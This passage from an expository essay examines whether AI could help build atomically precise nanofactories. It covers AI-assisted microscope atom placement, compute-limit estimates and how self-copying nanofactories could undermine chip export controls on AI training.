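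The optimist and the physicist hardly disagreed about diamond. The optimist put the chance that the nanofactory would consist of diamond-like material at about 5 per cent, and the physicist put it between 0 and 10 per cent. These estimates count against rod logic, whose parts have to be about as stiff as diamond. A factory made of something else might still produce excellent electronic computers, but Drexler's figures wouldn't apply to them.

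### AI at the microscope

So far, AI's contribution to placing atoms has been fairly modest. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes a system that uses a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange carbon monoxide molecules on copper:

1. A neural network finds the molecules in the microscope's image.
2. A second program decides which molecule should go to which site, and plans the paths.
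3. The microscope moves molecules with randomly chosen voltages, currents and speeds, which provides a record of what works.
4. A reinforcement-learning program trains on this record, then adjusts the settings during construction.

The system also corrects for drift and needs much less human help than usual. Sliding molecules across copper is very different from the bond-by-bond building of Cowie and colleagues, but both involve much of the same tedious work.

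In *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*, Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026) also expect machine learning to play a growing part in moving atoms and molecules. Their group at Nottingham includes Philip Moriarty, who once tried to build with diamond. They ask how far AI might complement the microscope user's skill over the next decade or so, a much more cautious question than whether it could build a nanofactory.

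Their review also describes a case in which good images misled researchers. In 2013 and 2014, several groups tried to see hydrogen bonds, the weak links between neighbouring molecules. The Nottingham images showed bright lines exactly where the bonds should be, nearly as bright as the much stronger bonds between carbon atoms. The researchers thought the approaching tip was shifting the electrons. Then Prokop Hapala, Pavel Jelínek and their colleagues showed that a simple model in which the end of the tip bends sideways produces the same kind of lines. An AI trained on such images could easily have made the same mistake. To avoid it, the AI would have to think of the rival explanation and collect the right data, and one of the Nottingham data sets took 29 hours to record.

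### From nanotechnology back to computing

If AI developed nanofactories, they could supply more computing for AI. In a 2025 article, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, called the manufacturing half of this loop an "industrial explosion". Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* lists three phases of this explosion: AI directs human workers, then robots build more robots without human labour, and finally atomically precise manufacturing takes over. The 2025 article estimated that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year using existing technology, and that molecular machines might eventually do so in days or weeks.

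A kilogram of nanofactory that doubled every week would become a million tonnes in 30 weeks. The evidence for such speeds comes partly from living things such as fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence on its own and prefers work like that of Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system and calculated that an economy with plenty of robots could double it in weeks. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

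Robots are still a long way from copying themselves. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, output doubles about every three years across all types of robot. Humanoid output doubles every six months, but manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The supply of precision gears currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, only five doublings above 2025 output. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise as suppliers respond.

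Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note, estimates how far the whole process could go. It measures progress in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were more hardware.

| Source of improvement | Possible increase | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10^12 | A future model trains on 10^29 operations, against 10^24 for a human lifetime; better data and algorithms than the brain's add another 10^4 to 10^10 |
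| Chip technology | 10^2 with today's kind of chip, 10^6 in all | Each calculation erases about ten bits at the Landauer limit |
| Chip production on Earth | 10^5 | AI's share of electricity rises a hundredfold, and solar power raises the supply 3,000-fold |
| Chip production in space | a further 10^9 | Solar collectors capture all the Sun's output |

These multiply to 10^23 on Earth and 10^32 with the whole Sun. The software figure is the least certain. The largest training run with a published estimate used about 5 × 10^26 operations, 200 times fewer than Forethought assumes. If a run of that size is enough to match what a person learns, the possible gain from better software is 200 times smaller.

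For ordinary logic, the limit is about 30 times lower than the chip figure. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers has about 340 gates, and each erases roughly one bit when the next calculation overwrites its result. Erasing only ten bits per multiplication requires reversible computing, which undoes most of the intermediate steps.

Molecular computers would belong in the second row. If Drexler is right, replacing the chips in Colossus 2 with rod logic would multiply its computing by about 8,600 at the same power. Training a model with that much more computing would raise its capability by about 1.5 points, according to the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to recent AI models. The leading models have been gaining 0.55 points a year, so this would be worth just under three years of progress, provided the trend continued that far and there was enough data. The same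 machine could instead run 8,600 times as many copies of an existing AI, which might matter more if that AI could already do research.

### What would happen to chip controls?

Governments can currently influence who trains the largest AI models by controlling the chips. In a 2024 paper on computing power and AI governance, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explained why this is practical. Large data centres are hard to hide, and chips are physical goods that sellers can withhold and inspectors can count. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips. The United States has used this concentration of suppliers since 2022 to restrict sales to China.

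Nanofactories would weaken all of these controls. A rod-logic computer as fast as Colossus 2 would be too small and use too little power to be detected from satellite pictures or electricity bills. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. On Drexler's figures, that much training would take 280 kilowatt-hours and cost $28. With a thousand times the friction it would cost about $3,500, which is still far too little for anyone to notice.

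More efficient chips alone would do less damage than a nanofactory that could copy itself. Silicon at its physical limit would also make today's training runs cheap, but a few enormous factories would still make the chips, and governments could keep counting them. A self-copying nanofactory would remove the need for those factories, and the countries that export controls now restrict would have the most to gain.

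Governments could try to control the nanofactories instead. They would have the best chance if a factory still needed one part from an outside supplier. Regulators might even require such a part, or allow factories to build only approved designs. But a single unrestricted factory could make these rules useless within days if it copied itself as fast as Drexler thought possible. The restrictions would therefore have to be in place before the first complete factory existed and work every time.
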